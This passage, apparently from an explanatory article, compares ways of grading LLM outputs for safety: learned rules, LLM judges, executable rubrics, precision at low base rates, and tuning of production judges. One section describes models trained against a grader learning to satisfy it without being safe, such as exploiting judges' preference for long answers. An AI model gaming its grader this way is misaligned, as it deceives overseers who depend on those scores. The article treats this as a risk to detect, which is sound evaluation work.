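The researchers also gave the same rules to the LLM in a prompt and had it make the final prediction. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the regression averaged 73.5% accuracy over the six tasks, and the prompt averaged 70.8%. Adding the learned weights to the prompt lowered its average to 68.6%. These results support leaving the arithmetic to a program. But a weighted sum is harder to audit than a logical rule, because its verdict can't be traced to a single rule. Some of the rules are also vague. One predicts that tweets in a personal voice will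 spread "when they convey authenticity", and a reader can only tell how the LLM interprets "authenticity" from its answers.

Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, learned scoring guides instead. A guide consists of several aspects, such as "organisation" for essays, each with instructions for assigning a score. A tree search, using 200 labelled samples per task, adds aspects and makes their instructions stricter or more lenient, spending more time on changes that bring an LLM's scores closer to human ones. Meng and Mao then either put the guide into a judge's prompt or used it to train a small judge, for which they had 800 to 2,400 labelled samples per task.

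On school essays, the small model Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with human scores was 0.29 without a guide, 0.32 with one in its prompt and 0.38 after training, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. On product reviews, putting the guide in the prompt barely changed the same model's errors. The search selected five aspects for essays, all of which appear in the six-part guide that human experts use. The researchers had named those six aspects in the prompt that generated the candidates, which makes the match less impressive.

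*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an older OpenAI system that used similar ideas to train a model instead of testing one. Researchers wrote a policy describing a good refusal, such as one with a short apology and no judgemental language. They broke this policy into propositions that are true or false of a reply, and fitted a function that turns the answers into a reward. They fitted the weight of each proposition to rankings based on the written policy, so experts did not have to discover the rules from individual cases.

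*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses an LLM once, to turn each written criterion into a Python function, and then scores texts with the code alone. It uses no labels. In the tests, each program had to pick the better of two texts. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of the program for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best of nine programs | Qwen3-30B judging the written criteria | GPT-5.5 without criteria |
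|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of arguments | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| General helpfulness | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 53% | 52% | 64% |

On medical advice, the benchmark most like safety grading, the nine programs scored between 40% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The code suggests why such programs judge meaning poorly. GPT-5.5's program for arguments uses word lists, and it counts "study", "according to" and the percent sign as signs of evidence, whether or not any study exists. Its list of insults includes "corrupt", so a sober accusation of corruption could lose points. Anyone who reads the code can at least see these faults. Dhole and colleagues found another fault in the code, where a function written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 declares a maximum score of 20 although its parts add up to 19.

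| System | What it learns | Labels | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILP rule set | Which predicates to combine, and how | Dozens to hundreds | The LLM's answers, if an LLM supplies the predicates |
| *RLIE* | Plain-language rules and their weights | About 400, half for validation | How the LLM applies each rule |
| Meng and Mao | Aspects to score, and how strictly | 200 for the guide, and up to 2,400 to train a judge | How the LLM scores each aspect and combines them |
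| *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* | How much each proposition counts | Rankings based on a written policy | How a model decides whether a proposition is true |
| Dhole and colleagues | Nothing | None | Nothing at the time of grading |

A fully transparent grader was therefore possible, but its accuracy on medical advice was near chance. Most systems that learn from labels or rankings still use an LLM to interpret the text.

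### When almost everything is safe

Most of the tests so far used samples with plenty of unsafe cases. Deployed systems usually produce far fewer, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let π be the share of outputs that are unsafe, r the share of unsafe outputs that the grader flags (its recall) and f the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

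Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and a grader has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 unsafe outputs and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be.

This applies to every kind of grader. For instance, in the main AutoSpec results on household robots, the learned rules wrongly flagged 4 of 48 safe traces and the LLM classifier 9. If only 1% of traces were unsafe, about 10% of the rules' flags and 5% of the classifier's would be correct.

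A few dozen expert labels aren't enough to establish a false-positive rate this low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 safe outputs in a row without a false alarm. Unsafe outputs that the grader missed are also hard to find. In the example, the grader passed 9,410 outputs, 5 of which were unsafe, so an expert who checks them at random will read nearly 1,900 on average for each unsafe one found.

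MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem. It runs LLM judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety or stating something false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second LLM did not confirm 94% of them. On one day, an upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11%, although the answers had not got worse.

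The team made three changes to 21 of the judges. Each judge could run up to five times on an answer and flagged it only if every run failed it. The team also chose the best model for each judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5. Finally, they softened many of the instructions, for example by telling a judge to pass anything debatable. Long checklists had caused many false alarms because each item gave the judge another reason to fail an answer, much as each extra rule in a rule set adds another way to flag one.

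| On 2,482 synthetic test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The judges also caught all of 570 severe failures that the team had written to check that the softer instructions still worked.

This is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence about safety than the totals suggest. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 concerned replies that were malformed or cut short. Three judges check for malformed, truncated or incomplete replies; the other 18 raised 38 flags, of which 13 (34%) were correct. The team also measured the result on the same 2,482 cases it used to adjust the judges. The 570 severe failures were deliberately obvious, so nobody knows how many moderate ones the new judges miss. Requiring all five runs to agree must also reduce recall somewhat. If a judge catches a failure 95% of the time and its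 runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 77% of the time.

LLM judges can also err in the opposite direction, by accepting bad outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by a group at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If 1% of outputs were bad, a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 95% of the time while missing three quarters of the bad outputs. The group proposed letting a minority of judges reject an output, the reverse of MagicSchool's unanimity rule. Neither rule is right in general, so a tester has to measure both kinds of error before choosing one.

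Combining two graders can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. If each had 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, counting only the outputs that both flagged would raise precision from 16% to 78% and lower recall to 90%. But LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with cheaper models built for this kind of grading. On HealthBench, the LLM judges repeated 56% of one cheaper model's errors, about twice what independent errors would produce. A jury of the three LLM judges never beat the best single judge, and did up to 12.8 points worse. A learned rule whose predicates are ordinary code might share fewer errors with an LLM judge than another LLM would, though nobody seems to have measured this for safety grading.

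### Passing the test without being safe

Any grader that influences how developers train or select models can lose its value. Outputs can satisfy a known, fixed rule without being safe, and a model trained against the rule may learn to produce such outputs. Dhole and colleagues warn of this risk for their own executable rubrics, especially if developers use them as training rewards.

Training can exploit an LLM judge too, even though the judge has no short rule to satisfy. For example, LLM judges tend to give long answers higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality, as Dev and colleagues note. Keeping the judge's prompt secret may not prevent this, because a model in training can learn which outputs score well from the scores alone.

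Testing either learned rules or an LLM judge requires some expert verdicts not used in training. If the grader's scores keep rising while the experts see no improvement, the model has probably learned to exploit the grader. With learned rules, people can then look for the condition that the outputs satisfy in the wrong way and change it, whereas any change to an LLM judge means testing everything again.

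### Which grader suits which job

A hand-written check is usually enough when the danger is visible in the output, as with a command that deletes files. Learning becomes useful when there are many such checks and nobody is sure how to combine them. ILP fits this situation best because code supplies the predicates and the finished grader contains no LLM.

If the organisation already has a written policy, it makes more sense to turn that policy into rules or a program than to infer it from labels. Strong models can apply a short policy directly. The case for fixed logic is stronger when the policy is longer, has more exceptions, or must produce the same verdict on the same output over time. SCOPE's programs gave more consistent answers than large models that read the whole policy.

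Learned rules are a reasonable choice for grading free text if experts can judge cases but can't state their rule, the relevant properties are mostly known, and an LLM can reliably answer questions about those properties. The experts also have to be available to label more cases, since the first batch rarely excludes the spurious rules. If the grader only has to rank outputs for review, a weighted combination of rules like RLIE's may do better than strict logic, because it can add up several weak signs of danger.

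An LLM judge is better when dangers are varied or new, since it can flag dangers that no predicate describes. It also suits early testing, before anyone has collected labels. The tester should show it a few rules at a time, record the exact model version where the provider allows it, and measure misses and false alarms separately.

Experts should grade the outputs themselves when there are only a few hundred and the stakes are high. Writing the vocabulary, labelling the examples, checking the predicates and testing the rule could easily take them longer than reading every output.
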